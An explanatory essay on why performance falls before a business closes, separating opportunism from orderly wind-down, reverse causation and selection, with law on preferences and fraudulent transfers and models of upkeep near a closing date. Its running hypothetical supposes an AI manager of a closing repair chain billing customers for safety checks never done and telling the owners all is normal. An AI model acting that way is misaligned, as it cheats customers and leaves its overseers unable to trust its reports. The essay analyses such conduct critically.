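# Telling opportunism from orderly wind-down and selection in behaviour before an exit

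## Four explanations for poor behaviour before an exit

People and organizations often do worse shortly before they leave. A manager close to retirement may stop investing, and a firm near closure may let its equipment run down. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) found that eBay sellers receive more negative feedback just before exiting than their lifetime average. Exit data are records of how people, sellers or organizations behaved in the periods before they left or closed. The pre-exit decline is the fall in performance, investment or care that often appears in these data, whatever its cause.

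A decline before an exit can have four explanations. One is opportunism, in which someone gains at the expense of a principal (the person or body on whose behalf they act), a customer or another counterparty by breaching a duty or concealing facts. Many readers of such data suspect opportunism, reasoning that people who are about to leave no longer fear the consequences. That suspicion is reasonable and has theory behind it. The same decline also appears when a business winds down sensibly, when the decline itself causes the exit, and when the worse performers are the ones who leave.

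### Why a known last period matters

Customers and owners can rarely check the quality of work in advance, so often the main thing that keeps a seller or manager careful is the business they would lose later. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) proposed that when no outsider enforces an agreement, a party walks away exactly when stopping now is worth more to him than the present value of everything he expects to gain by continuing.

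Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, a chapter of a game theory textbook, models a seller who chooses between good work, which is costly, and bad work, which costs nothing. Buyers find out afterwards and never return to a seller who has cheated. If good work costs 100 and the interest rate is 10 per cent a year, the lowest price that keeps the seller honest is 110. At that price, honest work earns 10 a year for ever, which is worth 100 today. Cheating earns 110 at the end of the year, also worth 100 today, and nothing after that. If this year is the seller's last, honest work earns only 10 while cheating still earns 110, because the seller has no later custom to lose.

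Taken strictly, the reasoning applies to every earlier year too. If the seller will cheat in the last year whatever happens, good conduct in the year before protects nothing, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this the chainstore paradox. Rasmusen concedes that it contradicts what many people think of as real behaviour, and reports that the most successful fix is to assume that the players lack some information. The argument also needs a definite end date. Cooperation can survive in a business that runs the same small risk of closing every year, because the business always has a future worth protecting, however long it has already lasted. The deciding factor is therefore the horizon, which is the time a decision-maker expects to remain in place, or expects the organization to operate.

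### One closing business, four stories

Suppose an AI system manages a chain of appliance-repair shops for its owners and knows that the chain will close in twelve months. During that year, spending on technicians' training falls, the vans miss scheduled maintenance and complaints rise. An observer who has only the yearly totals could explain these changes in at least four ways.

If the explanation is opportunism, the AI manager bills customers for safety checks that no technician carries out and tells the owners that all is normal, because no customer will come back and nobody will go through the books after the closing date.

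The manager may instead be running an orderly wind-down. A loyal manager would also cut spending and activity when little time is left for outlays to pay off. A two-year training course that starts now will never repay its cost, and a van due to be scrapped in December does not need a new gearbox in October. Some complaints follow because older vans break down and appointments are delayed.

The third explanation is reverse causation, in which poor performance causes the exit rather than the coming exit causing poor performance. In this version, customers had been drifting to a rival, money was short and repairs were getting worse, so the owners decided to close. Their last year would have been bad even if they had found the money to go on.

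The selection explanation depends on how this chain compares with the rest of the trade. Perhaps it was always careless, and careless chains are the ones that close. Complaints against closing chains will then exceed the usual rate for the trade, which looks like an increase even though no chain has changed its behaviour.

A real closure can easily combine all four explanations, so it is more useful to ask how much of the decline each one accounts for than which one is true.

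### Comparing the last year with one that never happened

Blaming the closing date for the decline means comparing the chain's last year with a counterfactual: an imagined version of the same twelve months, with the same customers and vans but a manager that expected to carry on. The textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* explains that we can observe only what happened, not the alternative. A larger dataset does not help, because it still cannot include a year that never happened.

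An example in the chapter shows how far a plain comparison can mislead. In a fictional hospital, a doctor who knows what is best for each of ten Covid patients puts five of them on ventilators. Those five live another 7.0 years on average and the other five live 7.4, so ventilators look harmful. But the five on ventilators would have lived only 2.6 years without them, so ventilators added 4.4 years to their lives. The comparison hides this gain because, without ventilators, these patients would have lived 4.8 years less than the other five.

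For exits, the quantity of interest is the horizon effect, which is the change in behaviour caused by having a short horizon instead of a long one, everything else equal. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that a later event cannot alter earlier behaviour, but the plan for it and people's knowledge of that plan can. They cite evidence that insurers in Pennsylvania changed their premiums before the federal government had approved the state's expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. For the repair chain, the counterfactual therefore concerns what the manager expects during the year, not whether the chain actually closes in December. If the owners reprieve the chain in November, eleven months of horizon effect have already happened, whereas a fire that destroys it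 without warning has no horizon effect beforehand.

### Splitting the decline

Suppose now that the observer has records of many repair chains, some of which closed. Let Y be the care a chain takes, as a score from 0 to 100 that covers training, van upkeep and the quality of repairs. The comparison people usually make is between the leavers' final year and the whole trade's ordinary standard in some earlier year, before anyone expected to close. That difference has three parts:

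Y(short) − Y(all, before) = (a) + (b) + (c)

- (a) = Y(short) − Y(long), the horizon effect on the leavers
- (b) = Y(long) − Y(leavers, before), the change the leavers would have shown anyway
- (c) = Y(leavers, before) − Y(all, before), the earlier gap between the leavers and everyone

Y(short) is the care the leavers took in their final year. Y(long) is the care the same chains would have taken that year if their managers had expected to continue. The equation holds by arithmetic because the two middle terms cancel. Reverse causation and any slump that hit the whole trade belong in (b), and selection is (c).

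With invented scores, it looks like this:

| Average care | Score | Can the observer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| All chains, earlier year | 80 | Yes |
| Later leavers, earlier year | 74 | Yes |
| Leavers, final year, had they expected to continue | 66 | No |
| Leavers, final year, as it happened | 50 | Yes |

Care is 30 points below the trade's old standard. Selection accounts for 6 of those points (80 to 74), the decline that was coming anyway for 8 (74 to 66), and the horizon effect for 16 (66 to 50). An observer can work out only the 6 points due to selection. The other 24 appear as a single drop, because the observer can't see the 66 that care would have scored without the horizon effect. Surviving chains help a little. If they also lost 3 points over the same period, a slump in the trade probably explains 3 of the 8. But they can't show how much of the decline came from problems specific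 to the chains that left.

Economists who study new policies have the same problem with changes that appear before a policy starts. Ban, Kédagni and colleagues (2022), in *From Pre-Trends to Bounds*, split the early gap between those a policy will affect and everyone else into a response to knowing about the policy in advance and a difference that would exist anyway. They add that the two can move in opposite directions and cancel out, so an unchanged gap does not prove that either is absent. A repair chain whose care holds steady in its last year could in principle be both recovering from a bad period and cheating.

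Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, builds a small model in which this can happen. A job training scheme takes workers with low earnings. Some of them have just had bad luck, so their pay would recover by itself. But workers who know that training is coming also look less hard for work, which lowers their pay. The data contain only the sum of these two changes, and nobody can separate them without a further assumption. Fenaroli traces the problem to the economist Orley Ashenfelter, who observed in 1978 that people's earnings fell just before they enrolled in job training.

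According to Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting pre-trends as anticipation*, researchers who see a change before a policy conventionally conclude that the policy's adoption was not independent of the outcome, although anticipation would explain the change equally well. Readers of exit data, by contrast, often attribute a decline before an exit to anticipation and forget that the decline may have caused the exit.

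### Splitting the horizon effect

Even the 16 points that do come from the short horizon are not all opportunism. Separating out the innocent part takes a standard of conduct, and the natural one is a faithful manager: a manager who does what the principal would want if fully informed, while keeping the organization's obligations to others. Write Y* for the care a faithful manager would take in the leavers' position. Then:

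- Wind-down = Y*(short) − Y*(long)
- Opportunism = {Y(short) − Y*(short)} − {Y(long) − Y*(long)}

The two add up to the horizon effect, Y(short) − Y(long). Suppose a faithful manager would have scored 70 in the final year with a long future ahead, and 60 with the closing date in view. Wind-down then accounts for 10 points. The actual managers scored 50, 10 below the faithful level, and would have scored 66 with a long horizon, 4 below it. The shortfall grew from 4 to 10, so opportunism accounts for 6 of the 16 points lost to the short horizon, and for 6 of the original 30.

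The formula counts the growth of the shortfall, not the whole 10 points, because some of the shortfall may have nothing to do with the exit. A chain that pads every bill by the same amount every year cheats in its last year, but it would have cheated just as much with ten years to go, so it scores zero. Its customers have every reason to complain, but in exit data its cheating falls under selection, as part of the earlier gap between leavers and all firms. A chain that would do honest work even if dishonest work had no consequences for it also scores zero. Rasmusen separates such firms from those that do good work to keep a good name, and the second kind should behave worse when they have less time left in business.

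An honest miscalculation can also contribute to the 6-point shortfall, for example when a manager cancels van repairs that would have paid for themselves by the summer. Behaviour counts as opportunism only if it involved a breach of duty or concealment. The scores are also averages over all the chains that closed, so by themselves they don't show that any particular manager behaved badly. Every manager may have slipped a little, or a few may have stripped their businesses while the others behaved well.

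### What each confusion costs

Owners who hold the managers responsible for all 30 points overstate the managers' fault by a factor of five. If owners mistake wind-down for opportunism, they punish an orderly closure and give the next manager a reason to keep training technicians and overhauling vans until the last day, at the owners' expense, to look loyal. If they mistake opportunism for wind-down, they excuse managers who looted the business. A planned closure explains cancelling a training course but not billing customers for checks that never took place, yet both appear in the yearly totals only as lower spending.

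Mistaking reverse causation for opportunism means blaming a manager for the slump that closed the business. It also suggests useless remedies, such as keeping the closing date secret from the manager, which would not help a chain that was already losing customers. Opportunism can also be mistaken for reverse causation, because people expect a failing firm's accounts to look bad and don't ask where the money went. Where selection is the explanation, extra supervision in the final year comes too late, because careless chains have served customers badly for as long as they have traded.

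Wind-down and opportunism are the hardest of these explanations to tell apart by collecting more records. Data on other chains or earlier years can at least narrow down (b) and (c), but Y*(short) is a judgement about what the chain still owed its owners and customers in its last twelve months, and someone has to argue for it.

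## What counts as opportunism before an ending

People need to agree on what opportunism is before they can argue about what the chain owed in its last year. The usual starting point is the economist Oliver Williamson, who built a theory of firms and contracts around the idea. *Opportunism and its Critics* (Williamson, 1993) defines it as "self-interest seeking with guile", which covers lying, cheating and stealing, as well as subtler conduct such as keeping to the letter of an agreement while violating its spirit. Williamson does not think most people behave like this most of the time, but he argues that contracts need safeguards to protect a well-behaved majority from a determined minority. If he is right, the opportunism in a set of closing firms probably comes from a few of them.

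Guile separates opportunism from ordinary self-interest. *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* (Organizations and Markets, 2006) sets out the contrast, which Williamson drew in an earlier book. People with simple self-interest bargain hard, but they answer questions truthfully and keep their agreements. Opportunists disclose information incompletely or distort it, often in a calculated effort to mislead. A repair chain that is closing down is merely self-interested if it haggles over the price of its old vans, but it is opportunistic if it winds back their odometers first.

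An observer can't see guile directly in a set of accounts. Four more visible signs could stand in for it: someone else bears a loss, someone breaches a duty, someone conceals facts, or the principal would object if fully informed. Relying on any one of these signs would misclassify some cases.

### Testing the four criteria

Closures cause losses even when everyone behaves well. If the repair chain gives its landlord the notice the lease requires before leaving, the landlord may go a year without rent, but the chain has kept its agreement. Even breaking a contract can be reasonable. Suppose finishing a job would cost the chain $5,000 and leaving it unfinished would cost the customer $1,500. Both can be better off if the chain stops work and pays the customer $2,000. Williamson calls this efficient breach and accepts that a good contract will allow for it. A test based on actual losses also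 misses some bad conduct. A manager who bets customers' deposits on a horse and wins leaves nobody worse off, so the test has to use the loss the manager should have expected when placing the bet.

Breach of duty is too broad as well, because people breach duties by accident. A technician who mistakenly fits the wrong valve lets the customer down but gains nothing. *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, a critique of Williamson, argues that contracts go wrong for several reasons besides opportunism. The criterion is also too narrow if "duty" means only the written terms. Suppose a service contract promises a yearly inspection of each boiler, and in the final year the technicians only glance at the boilers from the doorway. They have arguably kept to the wording without providing the service customers paid for.

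People can conceal facts without harming anyone. Owners negotiating the sale of their premises may keep the closing date quiet for a few weeks, and customers who get a sound repair in that time lose nothing. Others do harm openly; for example, a manager might tell customers in the last week that he is keeping their deposits and that they are welcome to sue a company with no money.

Whether an informed principal would object seems a more promising test, because it matches half of the faithful-manager benchmark, but it fails when the principal is the one who gains. The owners of the repair chain might know about the bills for safety checks that no technician carried out, and welcome them. They might also object to proper conduct, such as giving departing staff the severance pay in their contracts.

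A tighter version of the earlier definition is that people act opportunistically when they knowingly benefit themselves or someone they favour, at the expected expense of a principal or counterparty, by breaching a duty or by concealing facts that would have changed the other side's decision. The duty covers the evident purpose of an agreement as well as its wording. It is still useful to check whether an informed party would have objected, as long as the observer considers whoever bears the loss and not only the principal. For example, the observer can ask whether the customer would have bought the warranty, or the lender made the loan, on the same terms if they had known the facts.

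### Shirking, incompetence, gambling and looting

Shirking, or putting in too little effort, is one of several other kinds of conduct that can look like opportunism in exit data. It counts as opportunism when people knowingly take pay for effort they owe and do not give, but not when their pay falls with the work or their employer sees the slower pace and accepts it. Williamson criticises economists who study only shirking, because managers can misuse their position in many other ways, for instance to gain power, status or job security. A manager could also be opportunistic without shirking, for example by working hard throughout the final year to move assets to a relative.

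Someone who is merely incompetent doesn't exploit the ending knowingly and usually doesn't gain from it. The direction of the errors can help distinguish incompetence from opportunism. A careless bookkeeper in a closing firm would probably overcharge some customers and undercharge others, so carelessness is a poor explanation if every mistake favours the firm.

Gambling for resurrection means making long-odds bets with creditors' money in the hope of saving a failing business. Suppose the repair chain owes $100,000 and has only $60,000 left. If it closes now, the creditors get $60,000 and the owners get nothing. The owners could instead put all the money into a venture that has a one-in-five chance of returning $150,000 and otherwise returns $10,000. The venture returns $38,000 on average, a loss of $22,000. But the owners now have a one-in-five chance of keeping $50,000, which is worth $10,000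 on average. The creditors' expected payment falls from $60,000 to $28,000.

Owners who loot a firm do not need luck to profit. In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) studied the American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, that failed in large numbers in the 1980s. The government guaranteed the thrifts' deposits, so depositors had little reason to care how the owners ran them. Akerlof and Romer compare two amounts. V\* is the most the thrift can be worth after repaying its depositors, if the owners run it well. M\* is the most the owners can pay themselves before the thrift fails, given the accounting rules and the regulators. If M\* is no greater than V\*, the owners do best by running a sound business. If M\* is greater, they do best by choosing whatever investments let them take out the most now, paying themselves M\* and defaulting later, even if the thrift was healthy to begin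 with.

In an invented example that ignores interest, a thrift has $90 million of deposits and $10 million of its owner's money. Sound loans would bring in $102 million, leaving $12 million after repaying the depositors, so V\* is $12 million. Bad loans would bring in only $70 million, but they carry large upfront fees, which count as profit and let the owner pay himself $20 million straight away. M\* is therefore $20 million, more than V\*, so the owner makes the bad loans. After his payment, the thrift has $50 million left to repay $90 million of deposits, and the government has to cover the other $40 million. The owner is $8 million better off than he would have been with sound loans. Akerlof and Romer stress this imbalance between the owner's gain and the government's loss, and chose the word "looting" because rioters also destroy far more than they carry away.

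They also describe evidence that can separate looters from gamblers. Many of the failed thrifts kept poor loan records, did not verify what borrowers told them and sometimes did not require an application. A gambler would not lend like that, because the gamble only pays off if some of the loans are repaid, whereas a looter does not need good loans. The equivalent question in a closing business is whether the manager kept doing the easy things that a rescue would have needed, such as chasing unpaid invoices.

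Akerlof and Romer's basic model contains only legal transactions, so it is a hard test for any definition of opportunism. Their looter still meets the definition used here if he knows that the accounts overstate what the thrift is worth. Regulators set a minimum net worth to stop owners from taking out money that belongs to depositors, and he satisfies the rule while defeating its purpose. Gambling is less clear, because it is not opportunism when owners tell their lenders the odds and get their consent, but it is when owners hide the odds or when directors make the bet despite already having a duty to protect creditors.

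### Four hard cases

In October the repair chain sells a two-year warranty for $60, although the manager knows that the chain will close in December. This is opportunism, because the customer would not have paid $60 for about two months of cover. Small print saying that the warranty lasts only while the chain trades does not excuse the sale, because the manager is still hiding the planned closure. The sale would be honest if an independent insurer had agreed to honour the warranty, or if the chain disclosed the closing date and charged for two months. The chain sold warranties honestly before anyone considered closing, but it still owes those repairs, so a faithful manager would set money aside or pay another firm to take them over. Sales are harder to judge when closure is likely but the owners have not decided. A buyer would want to know about a serious risk of closure too, so the safest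 course is to stop selling long warranties at that point.

Paying a friendly supplier first harms the others only if there isn't enough money for everyone. Suppose the chain has $50,000 and owes five suppliers $20,000 each. If the manager pays one friend in full, the other four get $7,500 each instead of the $10,000 they would get from equal shares. The debt to the friend is real, but the manager has knowingly taken $2,500 from each of the others to help someone he likes. That is opportunism if he owes fair treatment to the creditors as a group, as a director of an insolvent company generally does. The answer changes if the supplier is the only source of a part the chain needs to finish jobs worth $40,000 and won't deliver until it is paid, because paying it first then leaves more for the rest.

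Whether refusing a refund in the last week is opportunism depends on whether the chain owed it. If a repair failed and the terms promised the customer's money back, a refusal that relies on the customer having no time to complain is opportunism. If the customer just changed their mind, the chain may have paid such refunds only to win repeat business, and a faithful manager could stop paying them once there is none to win. If the chain is insolvent, even a refund it owes may have to wait, because paying one customer in full leaves less for the others. An honest manager would then admit the debt and tell the customer how to claim it. Researchers who find that AI agents withhold refunds also need to check whether the refunds were owed.

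In the last case, the owners tell the manager to maximize the cash in the bank on closing day. A manager who took this literally would leave every bill unpaid. But a chain that closes with $100,000 in the bank and $30,000 of unpaid bills is no richer than one that pays the bills and closes with $70,000. A faithful manager would read "cash" as cash after debts, and would check with the owners if they seemed to mean something else. If they did mean it literally, their approval would not make it honest to leave the bills unpaid, because the suppliers never agreed to that. English law takes a similar view of companies that cannot pay their debts. In *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that shareholders cannot authorise or later approve a transaction that breaches the directors' duty to consider creditors. Owners who mean the order literally are opportunists, and so is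 a manager who knowingly carries it out.

### How insolvency law tests transactions

Courts have to judge conduct before a company failed from incomplete records, often years later. Legislators have responded by turning vague ideas about fair dealing into tests of particular transactions. The main American and British rules differ most in what they require about state of mind.

| Rule | Period it covers | State of mind |
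|---|---|---|
| US preference | 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, or one year for insiders | Irrelevant |
| US fraudulent transfer, by intent | Two years | Intent to hinder, delay or defraud |
| US fraudulent transfer, by value | Two years | Usually irrelevant |
| UK preference | Six months, or two years for connected persons | A desire to favour the creditor, which courts presume for connected persons |
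| UK wrongful trading | From the point when insolvent liquidation or administration had become unavoidable | What the director knew or ought to have concluded |

#### Preferences in the United States

A preference is a payment that gives one creditor more than its share of an insolvent debtor's money, like the payment to the friendly supplier. Under section 547 of the bankruptcy title of the U.S. Code (2024), a trustee, who gathers the bankrupt's assets for the creditors, can recover such a payment if it meets five conditions. The payment must have gone to a creditor, covered an existing debt, been made while the debtor was insolvent, been made within 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, and given the creditor more than it would have received in a liquidation without the payment. For insiders, such as a company's directors, the period is one year. Courts presume that the debtor was insolvent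 during the last 90 days, so trustees have to prove insolvency only for older payments to insiders. These conditions were unchanged as of 11 November 2026.

If the repair chain paid its friend within the period, the trustee could take back the $20,000 and give all five suppliers $10,000 each. The friend's main protection would be the ordinary-course defence. A creditor can keep a payment by proving that the debt arose in the ordinary course of business for both sides, and that the payment either followed their usual practice or was on ordinary business terms.

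The trustee does not have to prove that anyone intended wrongdoing. Before 1978, trustees had to prove that the creditor had reasonable cause to believe the debtor was insolvent. They rarely sued, partly because this was hard to prove, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit explained in *Barry M. Barash v. Public Finance Corporation* (1981). Congress removed the requirement for most creditors in 1978, and the U.S. Department of Justice records that a 1984 act removed it for insiders too.

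The Seventh Circuit, following a Congressional report, held that a creditor's state of mind has no bearing on the goal of sharing a bankrupt's assets equally, which was one reason for the change. In the repair chain, the other four suppliers lose $2,500 each whether or not the friend knew it was in trouble. Because intent no longer matters, a trustee can bring a claim with little more than dates, bank statements and a list of debts. Creditors also have less reason to rush to collect when they suspect that a customer is failing, because they may have to return the money.

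The disadvantage is that innocent creditors have to return money too. *Barash* concerned households that had gone bankrupt after making regular instalments on loans that were not in arrears. The court still held that the trustee could recover whatever had gone towards the unsecured part of each loan. The ruling depended on a rule limiting the ordinary-course defence to payments made within 45 days of taking on the debt. Congress repealed that limit in 1984, and in *Union Bank v. Wolas* (1991) the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the defence can cover payments on long-term loans. Borrowers' regular instalments are therefore much safer from recovery today. A supplier that is usually paid after 30 days, but this time is paid after 75, is at more risk even if it knows nothing about the customer's finances.

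Gotberg, in *Looking Backward, Looking Forward and Preference Liability in Reorganization Bankruptcies*, argues that the law should require repayment only from creditors who collected because the debtor was insolvent. She accepts that payments to these creditors look identical to innocent ones and that intent is hard to prove, which is why the ordinary-course defence replaced the old requirement. The defence is a rough substitute for intent, because it treats unusual payments as suspect and leaves routine ones alone. Gotberg also cites David Lander's finding that preference lawsuits recover only about 15 per cent of what trustees could in theory reclaim and add little to what creditors receive. The fixed periods also miss guilty payments. If the manager pays his friend 91 days before the filing, and the friend is not an insider, the trustee cannot recover the money as a preference.

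#### Fraudulent transfers

A preference pays a real debt, but selling a van worth $20,000 to the manager's brother for $2,000 takes $18,000 away from the creditors as a group. Under Section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, a trustee can undo such a sale if it took place within two years before the bankruptcy filing. The trustee must prove either that the debtor actually intended to hinder, delay or defraud creditors, or that the debtor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" while in financial trouble. For the second test, the debtor must have been insolvent at the time, become insolvent as a result, or been left with too little capital to run the business. It does not matter under this test whether the manager was dishonest or incompetent.

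For cases that do depend on intent, many states list circumstances that a court may consider, known as badges of fraud. The list in Michigan's statute includes a transfer to an insider, concealment, the debtor keeping control of the property afterwards, a recent lawsuit or threat of one, and a transfer of nearly everything the debtor owned. Aaron Hall, writing about Minnesota's eleven badges on his law-firm website, explains that courts rely on them because debtors rarely admit their purpose. The badges are evidence of intent, but no set number of them proves it. An orderly closure will often show one, because a business that is shutting down sells nearly everything it owns, but a concealed sale to the manager's brother is much harder to explain.

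A finding that a closing firm made a "fraudulent transfer" does not prove that its manager committed fraud. Many states use a model law on these transfers, and according to the Mississippi Secretary of State, its drafters renamed it the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act because they thought "fraudulent" had always been a poor description.

Value can also be hard to judge at the time. Akerlof and Romer describe a 1988 deal in which Southmark Corporation gave its Texas thrift, San Jacinto Savings and Loan, a group of companies in exchange for real estate. An investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million, and regulators approved the exchange. By 1990 it was clear that the companies were worth less than nothing. A reviewer who checked only for an independent valuation and official approval would have passed the deal.

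#### The British approach

The British preference rule still depends on the company's state of mind. A liquidator must show that a desire to put the creditor in a better position influenced the company's decision to pay. If the creditor is connected with the company, for example as a director, the court presumes this desire unless someone proves otherwise.

A court can infer from a pattern of payments that a company wanted to prefer one creditor. *Matthew Dix & Anor v Venkata Sudheer Kumar Reddy Chigili* (2026), a judgment of the High Court of Justice, concerned Max 99p, a chain of nine discount shops. A director had lent the company about £200,000 and resigned on 1 May 2018. Between April and July 2018 the company repaid him £147,659 while suppliers' bills went unpaid. One payment left £7.98 in the company's account and another left £1.15. He argued that he was only recovering his own money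 under a commercial agreement. The judge found that the payments did nothing for the business and that the company had wanted to prefer him. She added that the evidence would have shown this even without the legal presumption of such a desire. She contrasted the payments with an older case in which a struggling company gave its bank security so that the bank would not call in a loan. The court in that case found no desire to prefer the bank, because the directors hoped to keep trading and find a buyer.

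The case also shows how slow and difficult it can be to investigate motives. The judgment came nearly eight years after the payments. The liquidators had received few of the company's records and could not find the man who had taken over as its only director.

Wrongful trading, under section 214 of the *Insolvency Act 1986*, concerns directors who carried on when they knew, or ought to have concluded, that their company had no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation or administration. A court can order them to contribute to the company's assets unless they then took "every step" they should have taken to minimise creditors' losses. The court compares each director with a reasonably diligent person who has the skills the job requires and any extra skills that director has. Inexperience is therefore no excuse, and because directors can be liable through incompetence alone, a wrongful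 trading judgment does not prove guile.

The UK Supreme Court's *Sequana* decision deals with the period before that point. In May 2009 a company, AWA, paid its only shareholder, Sequana, a dividend of €135 million. AWA was solvent but faced pollution claims of uncertain size, and it entered insolvent administration almost ten years later. The court unanimously held that the directors had not breached a duty to creditors, because a real risk of insolvency in the future is not enough to create one. The majority held that the duty begins when directors know, or ought to know, that the company is insolvent or close to it, or that insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. From then on they must balance the interests of creditors and shareholders, giving creditors more weight as the company's position gets worse. Once insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable, creditors'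 interests come first. The court also held that a dividend can breach this duty even if it meets all the statutory rules on dividends, so following the accounting rules would not protect a British looter of the kind Akerlof and Romer describe.

By this standard, if the repair chain were a British company, its directors could not justify the earlier gamble. The chain is already insolvent, with debts of $100,000 and assets of $60,000, and the gamble would cost the creditors $32,000 on average to gain $10,000 for the owners. A risky venture could still be proper if it raised the creditors' expected payment.

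Directors' duty to consider creditors begins earlier than their liability for wrongful trading, as the barristers Morgan and Kreamer (2023) point out, and this can greatly increase what directors have to pay. Mondaq (2024) reports that a judge held directors of the failed retailer BHS liable for either £6 million or £21 million for wrongful trading, and for £110 million for breaching the duty to creditors from an earlier date. Mondaq calls the judgments controversial. Losses alone are not a breach, however, and *Court of Appeal narrows damages in Next Generation Holdings v Finch*, in the Solicitors Journal, reports a ruling that directors have no general fiduciary duty to stop their company from trading at a loss or while insolvent. An observer who sees a closing firm lose money every month still has to find out what the directors knew and whom they were trying to protect.

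Most closing firms never face any of these tests. A repair chain that pays its creditors in full before closing may still have cheated its customers, but no trustee or liquidator will look for preferences. Many insolvent firms also close without a formal process. Gotberg roughly estimates that about 900,000 new American businesses fail each year, while businesses filed only 23,107 bankruptcies in 2024. An observer with a large set of exit data therefore has to judge the payments in nearly all closures without a court's findings.

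## When cutting back is the right response to a closing date

Insolvency courts mostly examine payments that a company made, but much of the change in a closing business is spending that stops, such as spending on training courses and van repairs. To judge these cuts, an observer needs to know what a faithful manager who knew the closing date would have spent. That amount sets the level of care that the earlier formula called Y\*(short). For ordinary investment and upkeep, much of it can be calculated.

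### The payback rule

Suppose a course for one of the repair chain's technicians costs $6,000 and brings in an extra $500 a month, because she finishes more jobs and fewer customers return with the same fault. Its payback time, the time its returns take to cover its cost, is twelve months. If the chain has two years left, the course brings in $12,000 and is a good buy. If the chain has six months left, the course brings in only $3,000, and the chain loses $3,000 on it. A faithful manager stops booking the course once fewer than twelve months remain, even though the chain will then do slightly worse work until it closes.

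Delays and interest move the cut-off earlier. If the technician has to study for two months before she works any faster, the last sensible starting date is fourteen months before closing. Even without that delay, the course needs nearly thirteen months to pay for itself if the owners could earn 1 per cent a month on their money elsewhere.

Other outlays have other payback times, as these invented figures show:

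| Outlay | Cost | Extra earnings a month | Not worth buying with less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking system | $36,000 | $1,500 | 24 months left |
| Technician's course | $6,000 | $500 | 12 months left |
| Gearbox for a van | $2,400 | $400 | 6 months left |
| Set of drill bits | $100 | $100 | 1 month left |

If the owners announce the closure a year ahead, the manager should drop the booking system that day and the course almost at once. The sharp fall in investment can look alarming in the accounts, but it is what the owners should want. The manager should also run down stock, because a spare part that nobody fits before the closing date is wasted money. An AI agent that lets its inventory run down near the end of a simulated business may only be doing the same.

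### How upkeep should fall

A manager either books a course or doesn't, but upkeep is a matter of degree, and a small model can be used to work out the right amount. Let k be the quality of the chain's vans and tools, and m the amount of upkeep each month. A fraction d of the quality wears away every month, so k changes by m − d·k. The chain earns p·k a month before upkeep, which costs m²/2, so each extra unit of upkeep costs more than the one before, as when technicians have to do it on overtime. There is no interest, and the equipment is worth nothing on closing day.

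Suppose the manager adds one unit of quality with s months left. It earns p a month at first, but after u months only e^(−d·u) of it remains. Adding up its earnings until the closing date gives (p/d)(1 − e^(−d·s)). One more unit of upkeep costs m when the manager is already doing m, so it pays to do more until m reaches that sum. The best amount of upkeep is therefore:

m = (p/d)(1 − e^(−d·s))

The table uses p = 1 and d = 0.1, with money in thousands of dollars. The last column assumes the chain expected to continue until it learned of the closure twelve months ahead.

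| Months left | Best upkeep | Monthly cost of upkeep | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closing date | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 24.4 | 100 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 81 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 69 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Spending on upkeep halves on the day the manager learns of the closing date, and quality falls by almost half over the year, although the manager has done nothing wrong. Quality lags behind spending, so with three months left, spending is 74 per cent below its old level but quality is only 31 per cent below.

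Over the twelve months, this plan earns the owners about $827,000 after the cost of upkeep, more than any other plan. Keeping upkeep at 10 until the last day, perhaps to look loyal, would earn them $600,000, and stopping all upkeep at once would earn them $699,000. A manager who stops maintaining the vans on the day of the announcement is therefore not winding down properly either, and an observer could reasonably ask why.

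How early to cut back depends on how quickly the benefit of the work wears off. If d is 1 instead of 0.1, so that most of the benefit disappears within about a month, the best upkeep with three months left is still 95 per cent of its normal level. So a faithful manager would stop repainting the shops long before closing but keep oiling the tools until the last few weeks.

### Resale value and the original models

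If the chain can sell its equipment, upkeep also raises the sale price. Suppose each unit of quality on closing day adds v to that price. A unit added with s months left will have shrunk to e^(−d·s) by closing day, so the best upkeep increases by v·e^(−d·s). With v at 5, upkeep is 8.5 with twelve months left and 5.5 with one month left, compared with 7.0 and 0.95 without a sale. With v at 10, upkeep stays constant, because the buyer pays exactly what the extra quality would have earned the chain if it had continued. If v is above 10, upkeep should rise as the closing date approaches.

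Flood's *Optimal Investment Strategies for Renewable Facilities* (1998) gives an example in which the rent from a building does not justify any repairs for about the first two-thirds of a 20-year life, but the prospect of a sale justifies them after that. Flood calls these late repairs "cosmetic". In another example, the rent is good but repairs cost 1.6 times what they add to the sale price. The owner is right to maintain the building for six years and do nothing for the remaining fourteen, even though an inspector in year ten would find it neglected.

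These abrupt switches go back to Thompson's *Optimal Maintenance Policy and Sale Date of a Machine* (1968), which works out how to maintain a machine and when to sell it. The best policy is "bang-bang": the owner does either full maintenance or none. The switch is abrupt because each unit of upkeep costs the same. In the repair-chain model the cost per unit rises, so maintenance declines gradually instead.

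*Optimal Maintenance and Sale Age for a Machine Subject to Failure* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1971) models a machine that produces the same output at any age but becomes more likely to break down for good. The owner can pay to reduce that risk. The best rate of maintenance never rises as the planned sale approaches, but spending on it need not fall, because an older machine costs more to protect. Spending in the accounts can therefore stay steady while real upkeep declines. *The Machine Maintenance and Sale Age Model of Kamien and Schwartz Revisited* (Bensoussan and Sethi, 2007) confirms that the same decisions are best when breakdowns are modelled explicitly as random, and supplies a condition missing from the original proof.

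In all these models the machine's owner makes the decisions, so the cuts can't come from a manager cheating an owner. Hopland, Kvamsdal and Sandal (2019), in *An Analysis of Maintenance Schedules for Public Facilities*, reach a similar result for a government that runs a school or care home for the benefit of a typical voter. In their main case, upkeep rises as the building ages and then falls until the government takes it out of use. If the building has no value once it is out of use, the last bit of upkeep is worth nothing.

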